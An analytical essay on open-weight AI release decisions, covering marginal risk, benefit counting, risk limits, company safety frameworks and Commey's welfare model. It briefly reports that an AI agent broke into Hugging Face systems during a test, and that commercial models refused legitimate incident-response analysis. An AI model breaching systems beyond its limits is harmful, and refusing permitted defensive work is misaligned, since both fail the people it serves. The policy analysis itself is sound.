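In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) examine alternatives to open release in more detail. They accept that open-sourcing has so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI development, but argue that some highly capable models could pose extreme risks, such as helping people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that these risks may outweigh the benefits of open release.

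One paper examines three aims of openness: letting outsiders evaluate models, speeding up beneficial progress, and spreading control over AI. For each, it assesses how well the usual argument for open-source software applies to AI models, and what else might achieve the same aim. Developers could give researchers and auditors special access suited to their work, or release a model in stages, widening access as they learn more about it. To spread control, they could involve more people in developing and evaluating AI, and submit important decisions to democratic oversight.

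Seger and colleagues acknowledge that these alternatives have shortcomings. Someone has to decide which researchers get access, and a developer might turn away its critics. An API may also be too limited for the research. The OECD notes that some research into why models behave as they do requires changing the model's parameters directly, and so needs full or nearly full access.

A developer could share a model's weights only with vetted researchers, but the weights may still leak. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model as evidence that restrictions on who may use a set of weights are hard to enforce. Meta released it to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked online the next month. So an assessor can't assume that sharing weights privately avoids the risks of open release.

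Democratic oversight would not fully replace open weights either. It could give the public a say in one model's rules, but a community that disagreed with them still couldn't make its own version of the model.

### Which benefits count

If other arrangements can provide part of a benefit, only the rest counts in favour of open release. In the earlier invented example, open release produced 5.0 million dollars a year in benefits and hosted access produced 4.7 million. Suppose the benefits break down like this:

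| Benefit per year | Open release | Hosted access | Part that needs open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper software | $2.6 million | $2.6 million | $0 |
| Research | $1.9 million | $1.8 million | $0.1 million |
| Work with confidential records | $0.5 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Total | $5.0 million | $4.7 million | $0.3 million |

An advocate of release could truthfully cite 5 million dollars in benefits, but hosted access would also provide 94 per cent of that. The remaining 0.3 million is less than the 0.5 million in expected harm that open release adds. If the developer could recover the research lost under hosted access by giving vetted researchers more access, the extra benefit of open weights would fall to 0.2 million.

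Counting benefits can therefore weaken the case for release. A risk-only assessment that allowed up to 1 million dollars in added harm compared with hosted access would have approved this release, but the cost-benefit analysis favours hosted access.

Open release would instead be better if hospitals and banks gained 1.2 million dollars from using confidential records with open weights, and still only 0.3 million with hosted access. The benefits that needed open weights would then total 1.0 million, which is more than the added harm.

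Assessors should compare open release with what the developer would actually do otherwise. A programme for vetted researchers, for example, can't replace the benefits of open release if nobody will fund or run it. Assessors should mention better but hypothetical arrangements separately.

The benefit of releasing a model also depends on which other models are available. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese labs as the global default for open-weight AI. If an American developer withholds a model and users download a similar Chinese one, those users lose much less than the full value of the American model. A start-up that just needs a cheap model may not care which country it comes from, but the White House would still count a loss, because it wants leading open models to be American and "founded on American values".

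### Where to put the benefits

Defenders of a narrow risk assessment can accept all of this and reply that benefits belong in the release decision rather than in the risk assessment. Kapoor and colleagues' paper already separates the two this way.

Part of the disagreement is about what "risk assessment" means. The OECD uses the term for a process that includes benefits, while Kapoor and colleagues use it for an analysis of harm. If the decision-maker gets separate estimates of risks and benefits for the same options, it makes little difference whether they come in one document or two.

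The harder problem is making sure that someone estimates the benefits. A developer that has to publish a risk assessment but nothing about benefits may leave them to its launch announcement, where it isn't expected to give baselines or uncertainty. General work on openness can't fill this gap, because a release decision needs an estimate for a particular model. The OECD's *Benefits of AI openness*, for example, covers only benefits, but those of openness as a whole. Whoever produces the two estimates would also have to agree on where to count effects such as better cyber defence, which is a benefit but also reduces harm.

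They also disagree about what to do when the benefits are uncertain. Suppose the marginal risk is 2 million dollars a year and the marginal benefit could be from 1 million to 5 million. NTIA's rule would probably let the developer publish, since the risks don't clearly outweigh the benefits. For the most capable models, Seger and colleagues would be more inclined to start with restricted access, because a developer can publish the weights later but can't take them back.

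Waiting also has a cost, which depends on what people can use in the meantime. In the table above, a year of hosted access instead of open release costs 0.3 million dollars in benefits. A mistaken open release could cause harm for years, but waiting is useful only if the developer learns something from it. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the models in question, so a developer that waits a year for proof of danger may still not have it.

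## The case for setting a risk limit before weighing benefits

A developer can make part of the release decision before it has a model to release. Under a two-stage rule, it first sets the highest risk that any release may carry and rules out every option above that limit, however large the benefits. It then compares the remaining options and may use their benefits to choose between them.

The two-stage rule gives a different answer from a cost-benefit analysis only when the option with the largest net benefit is above the limit. In the invented example with three options, hosted access added 1.5 million dollars a year in expected harm compared with no release, and open release added 2 million. If the limit is 1.75 million, hosted access passes and open release fails. If the benefits of open release then rise from 5 million dollars to 50 million, a cost-benefit analysis strongly favours publishing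 the weights, but the two-stage rule still leads to hosted access. By these estimates, the developer would give up 44.8 million dollars a year in net benefit to keep expected harm 0.5 million lower.

That is a bad trade-off if the estimates are right. The case for the rule is much stronger for harms such as a biological attack, where the estimates may be badly wrong and a mistake could do enormous harm.

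### Why a large benefit should not buy extra risk

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, argues that developers should publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. One reason it gives is that open weights have "no undo button", so a developer that underestimates the risk cannot reverse the release.

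A cost-benefit analysis can account for irreversibility by putting a value on keeping the choice open, so irreversibility alone doesn't require a separate limit. A limit is useful if analysts are likely to misjudge the risk, and there is reason to think they are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

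If tests can miss dangers, the limit needs a safety margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests setting the limit well below the level of human experts, especially for models intended for open release, and gives half the experts' level as an example. If experts score 80 per cent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the limit would then be 40 per cent. Suppose a model scores 36 per cent, but the test has so few questions that the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 42 per cent. Because that range includes the limit, the evaluators should run a larger test before concluding that the model has passed. The paper also recommends setting some limits without assuming that safeguards will reduce the risk.

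Another reason for a limit is that most of the people a misused model might harm never agreed to its release, and some of them will gain nothing from it. Fischhoff makes a similar objection to cost-benefit analysis. A limit protects these people however much others gain. But a limit on total harm protects them only weakly, because all the harm it allows could fall on one small group. A limit on the risk to each person would fit this argument better.

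The argument from consent also depends on something like the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit. Without such a view, the argument would count against withholding a model too, because patients whose hospital goes without a useful tool didn't agree to that either.

Commercial pressure is a more practical concern, because a developer with a launch date has a strong incentive to find large benefits, and claims about benefits are hard to check. If a big enough benefit can justify any risk, such a developer can probably make a case for one. Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on demonstrated safety rather than "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure".

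Many large developers have published safety policies that work roughly like this. Zhang describes them as nested if-then commitments, in which a company applies safeguards chosen in advance if a model's capabilities cross a threshold. But he says nobody knows whether companies would keep these commitments under pressure.

### Choosing the limit already involves benefits

The main objection to the two-stage rule is that benefits still influence the first stage, only less visibly. A limit of zero would rule out almost every release, because hardly any capable model is free of risk. Anyone who picks a higher limit must think something makes the extra risk worth accepting, and the obvious candidate is the benefits.

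Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, shows how a judgement about benefits can enter a risk limit. For models above Meta's lowest risk level, the policy gives an illustrative standard based on a test about biological weapons. The model must refuse or respond safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use typical methods of getting round safeguards. Requiring 95 per cent on both would be safer, but it would cost more and would probably block more legitimate questions from biologists. Choosing 80 and 40 therefore involved deciding, at least implicitly, how much usefulness to give up for safety.

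Defenders of the rule can accept this and still think it worthwhile. Speed limits reflect the value of travelling quickly, but a late driver can't exceed one by arguing that this journey is important. In the same way, whoever sets a risk limit can consider the benefits of open models once, for a whole class of models, before anyone knows whose product launch depends on the limit. NTIA similarly suggested that officials consider benefits while setting thresholds.

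However, a risk limit may need exceptions, just as most countries let ambulances break the speed limit. If an open model could help to stop a pandemic, few people would want a rule that excluded that benefit from the decision. But allowing exceptions would turn the limit into a strong presumption. Someone would then have to decide which benefits are exceptional, and would face some of the pressure that the limit was supposed to remove.

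A general limit also can't reflect how much the benefits vary from one model to another, so it will block some releases that would have done more good than harm. Whether the limit is still worthwhile depends on how badly people would misjudge individual cases without it, and on who sets it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, AI companies are often left to decide how much risk to accept, although regulation can identify risks that the law prohibits. A company that sets its own limit in advance is under much the same commercial pressure as when it later decides whether to release a model.

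### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published the framework by Tse and colleagues in 2026. It covers open-weight models whose capabilities in dangerous fields approach or match those of the best available models. The framework is a useful test of the two-stage rule because it has a chapter on benefits and also sets a level of risk at which release stops.

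The benefits chapter comes before any discussion of risk. Tse and colleagues divide the benefits into outside scrutiny, research, adoption and innovation, and a wider distribution of power. For example, security testers can attack an open model with the same public tools that real attackers would use, people without reliable internet can run a model locally, and communities in developing regions can study and adapt advanced AI. But the chapter has no estimates for any model, and Tse and colleagues write that these benefits don't by themselves determine whether a developer should publish a particular model's weights.

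For the limits, they start from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. It has "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. Tse and colleagues then adjust the safety margin for open weights along four dimensions:

- *Deployment environment* is where people run the model and who oversees it. After an open release, this could be a hospital or a home computer that nobody monitors.
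- *Threat source* is who or what might cause the harm. The people involved range from ordinary users to groups with as much money, data and computing power as a developer.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do that makes a harm possible. For open weights, the assessor considers what a well-resourced group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, which may be much more than the released version will do.
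- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. It is higher, for example, if companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are asking for.

The environment, the threat source and the capability determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula or units for this comparison and call it a holistic judgement. They conclude that an open model should reach the threshold at a lower capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can control where they use it.

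The two-stage rule seems to require a fixed threshold, but Tse and colleagues say that the same capability can be above or below the threshold, depending on the resilience of the society that receives the model. Because people everywhere can download the weights, a developer that considers only its own country's resilience could publish a model that is too dangerous for a country with weaker defences. Considering resilience also brings one benefit into the first stage, since Tse and colleagues think open models can strengthen a society's defences.

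The result of the assessment puts a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting sites | Restricts or stages the release, for example by admitting vetted researchers or offering hosted access while it evaluates publishing the weights |
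| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again |

Risk alone defines these zones, so a very useful model gets the same colour as a useless one with the same risk. However, Tse and colleagues also tell developers to "weigh the added risk of open release against the added benefit". They give no list of benefits to count, no common unit, and no rule for how far the benefits must exceed the risk.

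They also don't link this weighing to a particular zone. It can't matter in the red zone, where the developer has to suspend release anyway, and there is little to weigh in the green zone, where the developer is told to go ahead with full release. That leaves the yellow zone, where the developer has to choose between several kinds of restricted access. This reading fits the surrounding advice, which is mostly about choosing how to release a model and uses Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as the example. It is unclear whether large benefits could ever justify publishing the weights of a yellow-zone model immediately. The table suggests that they couldn't, but the instruction to weigh benefits would have little point if it never changed a decision.

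The framework is therefore a two-stage rule whose second stage is unfinished. The first stage also relies heavily on the developer, because Z.AI would make holistic judgements about the resilience of whole societies while deciding whether to publish its own products.

### Ten releases that each pass

A limit on marginal risk can fail even when every developer follows it. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 argued that comparisons of marginal risk need a stable threshold of tolerable risk. Without one, each release can look harmless compared with the models already available while the total risk keeps growing, which is the "boiling frog" problem that the OECD also describes.

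Suppose, with invented figures again, that ten developers publish one model each. An attack would still do 500 million dollars of harm, and the chance of one starts at 2 per cent a year. Each release raises that chance by 0.18 percentage points, which adds 0.9 million dollars a year in expected harm, below the limit of 1 million for a single release.

| Models released | Yearly chance of attack | Expected harm per year | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
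|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | $10.0 million | – | – |
| 1 | 2.18% | $10.9 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| 5 | 2.90% | $14.5 million | $0.9 million | $4.5 million |
| 6 | 3.08% | $15.4 million | $0.9 million | $5.4 million |
| 10 | 3.80% | $19.0 million | $0.9 million | $9.0 million |

All ten releases pass, but expected harm nearly doubles because each model becomes part of the baseline against which the developer assesses the next one. NTIA's definition of marginal risk would have this effect, since it covers only the risk a release adds to that of open weights already in circulation.

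A fixed limit on total expected harm would prevent this. If the total may never exceed 15 million dollars a year, the first five models pass and the sixth does not. But the sixth developer could fairly complain that its model is no more dangerous than the first. The earlier models have used up the allowed risk, and nobody can withdraw them to make room. A company can't enforce such a limit through its own policy because the total depends on what other companies publish, so a government or some shared body would have to enforce it.

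The example also leaves out benefits. If each release brings 1.5 million dollars a year in benefits, the ten together bring 15 million and add 9 million in expected harm. Each release would pass a cost-benefit analysis, and society would benefit overall if the estimates were right. The example therefore shows that limiting the risk of each release doesn't limit the total. To show that the total itself needs a limit, one must also argue that some level of risk is intolerable whatever people gain, perhaps because society could not recover from the harm.

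In practice, the extra risks from successive models may not add up so neatly. The tenth model might add very little if attackers can already do everything they want with the ninth, and defences may improve in the meantime. A later model could also add more risk than earlier ones if it supplies the one skill that attackers lacked. Tse and colleagues accept that the total can build up, and ask developers to review periodically whether the trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. If such a review raises the threshold because risk has already gone up, it will let the total keep growing.

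The *International AI Safety Report* does not treat a stable threshold as a substitute for considering benefits. It lists weighing marginal risks against marginal benefits as a challenge for policymakers, and says there is no single correct answer because priorities differ. Policymakers can keep a stable threshold and still weigh benefits if they set the threshold first.

### Where company policies and the EU Code let benefits in

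Meta has emphasised benefits since its first policy. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) described that policy as designed to maximise the benefits of advanced AI for society while guarding against the most serious risks. At the time, Meta would not release a model rated "high" risk and would stop developing one rated "critical".

In April 2026 Meta replaced these instructions with "deploy with mitigations" and "develop with mitigations". It also made the ratings easier to reach. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now it qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to one. More models should therefore count as high-risk, but a high rating no longer rules out release if Meta has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

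This condition is harder to meet for open-weight models. Meta says it will test safeguards on open releases against attackers who can train the model further. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove current safeguards.

Meta's policy covers benefits in several places. Meta lists a model's expected benefits when it plans the model, and a separate section explains why it considers them. Meta calls measuring benefits "an imperfect science", partly because risks and benefits often appear at different times, and says that even the importance of a gain in revenue or productivity to society is open to subjective judgement. It still wants to consider benefits so that it chooses safeguards that don't destroy the model's usefulness. Like Tse and colleagues, it gives no method for weighing them. A note on models with moderate or lower risk adds that final decisions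 may consider "additional factors", which could include benefits. Nothing in the policy lets benefits justify a catastrophic risk above moderate, so the policy as written follows the two-stage rule.

Meta's definition of catastrophic risk also offers some protection against accumulation. It covers only outcomes that people could not bring about using existing tools other than general-purpose AI. The baseline therefore excludes earlier AI models and doesn't rise each time somebody publishes another one.

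The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", and developers who sign up must define measurable risk tiers or, for some risks, other criteria. They may release a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. If the risks are unacceptable, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Withdrawing a model has little effect once people have copied the weights, so the safety of an open release depends almost entirely on the assessment beforehand. One safeguard the Code suggests is to withhold the weights from download at first.

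The measures on accepting risk don't mention benefits, and neither does the list of reasons that a developer must give the EU's AI Office for going ahead. An introductory principle does encourage developers to find precise safeguards that keep useful capabilities, for instance by reducing biological risks without unduly weakening a model's value for medicine. As at Meta, the principle affects how a developer reduces a risk, but not how much risk it may accept.

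| Policy | What decides whether release may go ahead | Where benefits come in | Can benefits justify exceeding the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | The model's risk zone | In the opening chapter, and in choosing how to release the model | No in the red zone; unclear in the yellow zone |
| Meta | Whether catastrophic risk is moderate or lower after safeguards | In planning, in choosing safeguards, and possibly in the final decision below the limit | No |
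| EU Code | Whether the developer finds systemic risk acceptable, with a margin | In choosing safeguards | No, but developers set their own criteria |

Other companies' published policies look similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises a dozen of them as of early 2026. OpenAI would halt the development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had adequate safeguards, and Amazon would not deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, mentioned open release only for its lowest risk level. All of these companies define their levels by capability or risk, but the definitions don't show whether benefits influence how strictly the companies apply them. The report also notes that such policies typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power. Without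 such limits, a company has to judge whether a risk is "high" or "moderate", which leaves more room for benefits to affect the result than comparing two numbers would.

The objection about choosing the limit also applies to the Code. A developer that values openness highly could set lenient criteria without mentioning benefits. But it would have to justify them to the AI Office, which a purely internal policy would not require. The Code also addresses commercial pressure inside the company. Except at smaller firms, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also be in charge of work that may create it, such as research or product development.

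Outsiders have had little chance to check whether companies keep to their limits. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues pointed out that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own policy, which did not require one. The 2026 version of the policy commits Meta to publishing a report on every frontier model release, open or closed, including the reasons for the decision. Meta can still rewrite the policy, as it did in April 2026. Companies that sign the Code can also revise their criteria, but they must record what they changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

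## Whether defensive benefits can be kept out of a risk analysis

When a company sets a risk limit, it can ignore the value of cheaper software because that doesn't change how likely an attack is. Defensive benefits are harder to leave out because they do change it. If a hospital's security team uses an open model to find a flaw and fixes it before anyone exploits it, the release has made an attack less likely. An analysis that leaves out the fix overstates the net harm of release, so an accurate analysis has to count this benefit.

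In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, after guardrails stopped leading US models from helping. According to Commey, the team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and commercial models refused requests that contained real attack commands. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also let Hugging Face avoid sharing the evidence with outside companies. But nobody has tested other models on the same evidence under matched conditions, so it is unclear how much harm the open model prevented.

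### Counting defence once

In the invented example from earlier, publishing a model raised the yearly chance of a 500-million-dollar attack from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent and brought 5 million dollars a year in other benefits. Suppose the rise of 0.4 points combines two opposite effects. Attackers using the model would raise the chance to 2.9 per cent, adding 4.5 million dollars a year in expected harm. Defenders using it would lower the chance to 2.4 per cent, preventing 2.5 million of that harm.

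| Treatment of defence | Harm per year | Benefit per year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | $4.5 million | $5.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Subtracted from harm | $2.0 million | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Listed as a benefit | $4.5 million | $7.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Counted in both places | $2.0 million | $7.5 million | $5.5 million |

A cost-benefit analysis gives the same result whether analysts subtract defensive benefits from the harm or list them as benefits, as long as they count them only once. Under a risk limit, this choice can change the result. With a limit of 3 million dollars, the release passes if analysts subtract defensive benefits from the harm but fails if they list them as benefits.

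Kapoor and colleagues include defence in their assessment of risk. The third and fifth steps of their framework cover existing defences and new ones, including those that open models could help people build. They cite work by Liu and colleagues showing that language models can extend OSS-Fuzz, a tool that looks for bugs by feeding software unusual inputs. They also note that Google uses language models in VirusTotal, its malware detection service, to explain what suspicious code does.

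Like any other benefit, defence counts in favour of open release only if it depends on open weights. Project Glasswing is an example of defence without them. Through it, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking abilities. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

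The Hugging Face case supports the opposite conclusion, because hosted models refused the work. But public release was not the only possible remedy. Commey suggests that hosted providers could offer an emergency mode for identified incident responders, or that critical organisations could keep a vetted model on their own machines without anyone publishing it.

Whether a defensive benefit counts as a reduction in risk also depends on the scope of the analysis. A better tool for fixing software reduces the risk in an analysis of cyberattacks, but in an analysis of biological weapons it is a benefit unrelated to the harm being assessed. An assessor who adds all misuse together could therefore let a gain in computer security offset a greater danger of a pandemic. People who object to trading benefits for catastrophic risk would presumably object to that trade as well, even though both sides are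 counted as risk.

Like net benefit, a net figure for harm doesn't show who gains and who loses. For example, large firms might protect themselves with an open model, and attackers might then turn to small clinics. An assessment can avoid some of these problems by reporting the harm attackers add separately from the harm defenders prevent.

### How Commey's welfare model works

Commey includes the benefits to defence in the estimate of harm but keeps most other benefits separate, so that readers can see the effect of each. The aim is to find which of the four release policies would be best for society: controlled access, early access for selected defenders (the "defender-first window"), safeguarded open weights, or minimally restricted open weights.

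The result depends on three kinds of actor. If the developer withholds the AI model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers have few such options, and there are more of them when access is easy. Distributed defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

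Commey then asks how long sophisticated adversaries and defenders would need to find an adequate substitute under controlled access, assuming that each group's chance of finding one stays constant over time. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43, so controlled access delays defenders more. Open release gives both groups the capability immediately, but it also gives it to opportunistic attackers.

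Harm in each period is the sum of an amount that depends on the gap between what sophisticated adversaries and defenders can do, and a separate amount for opportunistic misuse. The first amount grows faster than the gap. Defenders become more effective when more of them take part, because they look after different software in different places. The baseline assumes that default safeguards stop 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse but make defenders 13 per cent less effective, and that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards.

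Finally, all of this goes into one sum:

welfare = discounted benefits − discounted harm − irreversible loss

Benefits here include privacy, the ability to audit a model, competition, local control and service resilience. Releasing open weights carries a one-time, irreversible loss because nobody can recall them. The defender-first window also carries a loss for each year of delay. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, a harm one year away counts for about 70 per cent of the same harm today, and a benefit of 1 unit a year forever is worth 1 ÷ 0.35, or 2.86 units.

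One assumption unfavourable to controlled access is that distributed defenders get no defensive capability from the hosted service and have none until they find a substitute. That may be realistic if hosted models refuse security work, as they did for Hugging Face, but it is unlikely to be true of every defender.

### When adversaries can get the capability anyway

The faster sophisticated adversaries can find a substitute, the less withholding achieves against them. In a simplified version of the calculation, in which harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey shows how this changes the comparison between broad release and controlled access. With the symbols renamed:

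advantage of release = A + M × s ÷ (s + r)

A is the advantage of release if these adversaries could never find a substitute. It includes the benefits of release, opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss, and it may be negative. M is the total discounted harm that adversaries would do with the capability if they had it from the first day. The rate at which they find substitutes is s, which is 1 divided by the average number of years they need to find one, and r is the discount rate.

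The fraction s ÷ (s + r) is the share of M that will happen even if the developer withholds the model, and it rises from 0 towards 1 as substitution gets faster. Suppose M is 3 and A is −1.5, which are invented values. Release is then better than withholding if the fraction exceeds one half, meaning s is greater than r. At a discount rate of 0.35, this is true if adversaries take less than about 2.9 years on average to obtain a substitute.

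Such a point does not always exist. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss are large enough to make A −3.5, release does more harm than good even when adversaries already have a perfect substitute, because M can add back only 3. If the benefits are large enough to make A positive, release does more good than harm even when adversaries could never find a substitute. So the argument that "our rivals will get it anyway" decides the question only within a certain range, which the benefits help determine.

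Defenders are not guaranteed to be slower than adversaries at getting a capability without the release, either. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries would need five years on average to get it elsewhere, and defenders eight months. A year after release, the release has given adversaries about 3.7 times as much additional capability as defenders, because defenders could mostly have found it elsewhere by then.

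### What happens to the ranking without benefits

With baseline inputs, Commey finds that a defender-first window of 1.72 years gives the highest welfare, at −1.067. Safeguarded open weights come a close second at −1.112, controlled access scores −1.459, and minimally restricted weights come last at −1.955. The units are arbitrary, and the negative numbers mean only that harm exceeds benefits under every policy. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, not real-world estimates. The window is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so its length isn't a recommendation.

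Commey does not publish a ranking without benefits, but the paper includes enough inputs and equations to calculate one. The parts of each welfare figure and the last column of this table were calculated from these and are not Commey's own results. The last column assigns every policy the benefits of controlled access and changes nothing else.

| Policy | Benefits | Harm | Irreversible loss | Delay cost | Published welfare | Welfare with equal benefits |
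|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | 0.752 | 1.439 | 0.208 | 0.172 | −1.067 | −1.590 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.971 | 1.703 | 0.380 | 0 | −1.112 | −1.855 |
| Controlled access | 0.229 | 1.688 | 0 | 0 | −1.459 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted weights | 1.143 | 2.578 | 0.520 | 0 | −1.955 | −2.869 |

Safeguarded open weights bring 0.34 units of benefit a year and controlled access brings 0.08. The discounted difference is (0.34 − 0.08) ÷ 0.35, or 0.74. Removing it lowers safeguarded open weights from −1.112 to about −1.85, well below controlled access. The harm figures still include defensive benefits, so leaving those out can't explain the change in ranking. The two policies cause almost the same harm, 1.703 and 1.688, and the choice between them depends on whether the other benefits are worth more than the irreversible loss.

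In a risk-only analysis, whether the defender-first window or controlled access ranks first depends on how the analyst classifies the delay cost. The window brings 0.17 units of benefit a year until public release and 0.34 afterwards. Without the extra benefits, its welfare falls by 0.52, to −1.59, which is also below controlled access. Lengthening the window from 1.72 to two years raises its welfare only to −1.57. But the −1.59 includes a delay cost of 0.17. If that cost stands for benefits people miss while they wait, a risk-only analysis should drop it too, and the 1.72-year window then scores about −1.42, slightly above controlled access.

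With the same inputs, safeguarded release adds 0.40 units of harm and irreversible loss compared with controlled access if the analyst counts what defenders do with the capability. If the analyst leaves defence out under both policies, safeguarded release adds 1.58 units, which makes the marginal risk look about four times as large.

Defence isn't fully separate from other benefits. Commey's benefits include service resilience and the ability to audit a model, and both could help to prevent or limit harm. Some of the 0.74 might therefore belong in a careful risk analysis, although the inputs don't show how much.

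The assumption about hosted access matters at least as much. If defenders could use the controlled service from the first day, with the limited reach that Commey gives them under that policy, controlled access would score about −0.95 and rank first, even with all the benefits of the other policies restored. How much open weights help defenders therefore depends partly on how many of them a hosted service already helps.

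### How sensitive the ranking is

Commey also ran the calculation with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly across chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights ranked first in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent.

A policy that ranks first in 43.6 per cent of the combinations doesn't have a 43.6 per cent chance of being best, because nobody has shown that the combinations are equally likely. Each policy's share of first places also changes with the ranges. Controlled access ranked first in 7.7 per cent of combinations when Commey used narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones, close to the 33.4 per cent for safeguarded open weights.

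The share for controlled access fell from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent as adversaries' substitution went from the slowest quarter of its range to the fastest. It fell more sharply, from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent, as the extra benefits of the other policies went from the lowest quarter to the highest. Opportunistic misuse had a larger effect in the opposite direction, raising the share from 2.5 to 38.2 per cent. So in this exercise the size of the benefits mattered at least as much as the speed of substitution, although arguments about release focus far more on substitution.

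With the published benefits, safeguarded open weights beat controlled access if sophisticated adversaries need less than about three years on average to find a substitute. With equal benefits, the threshold falls to about seven weeks. Both figures are again calculations from Commey's equations, with all other inputs at the baseline.

### How far open models are behind closed ones

Real substitution times are unknown, but several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. They compare an open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well and count the time between the two.

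The most direct evidence on hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cybersecurity index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Three other comparisons measured general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch's broader index, and *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete. The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), used a different index.

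| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
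| Raschka | December | General ability, Amazon Ergo (best US open model) | 177 days |

AISI's tests showed that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025. Lee and Barry's later figure of 6 to 7 months doesn't show that the gap widened again, because they used a different measure. But their figure came after a large jump in closed models' hacking abilities in April 2026, and AISI had warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

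The two ends of AISI's range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there is little evidence of how a model would do against a well-protected company.

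All these gaps compare open models with closed models that the public could use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The closest substitute for a new open model may also be another open one. The US government's CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the greatest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out. For such a model, the gap to the next-best open model would be a better measure of marginal risk than the gap to the best closed one.

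Gaps of three to seven months fall between the seven weeks and three years calculated above. If adversaries needed that long to find a substitute, safeguarded open weights would beat controlled access with the published benefits but lose if the benefits were equal. A risk assessment would therefore still have to estimate benefits, even with evidence on substitutes.

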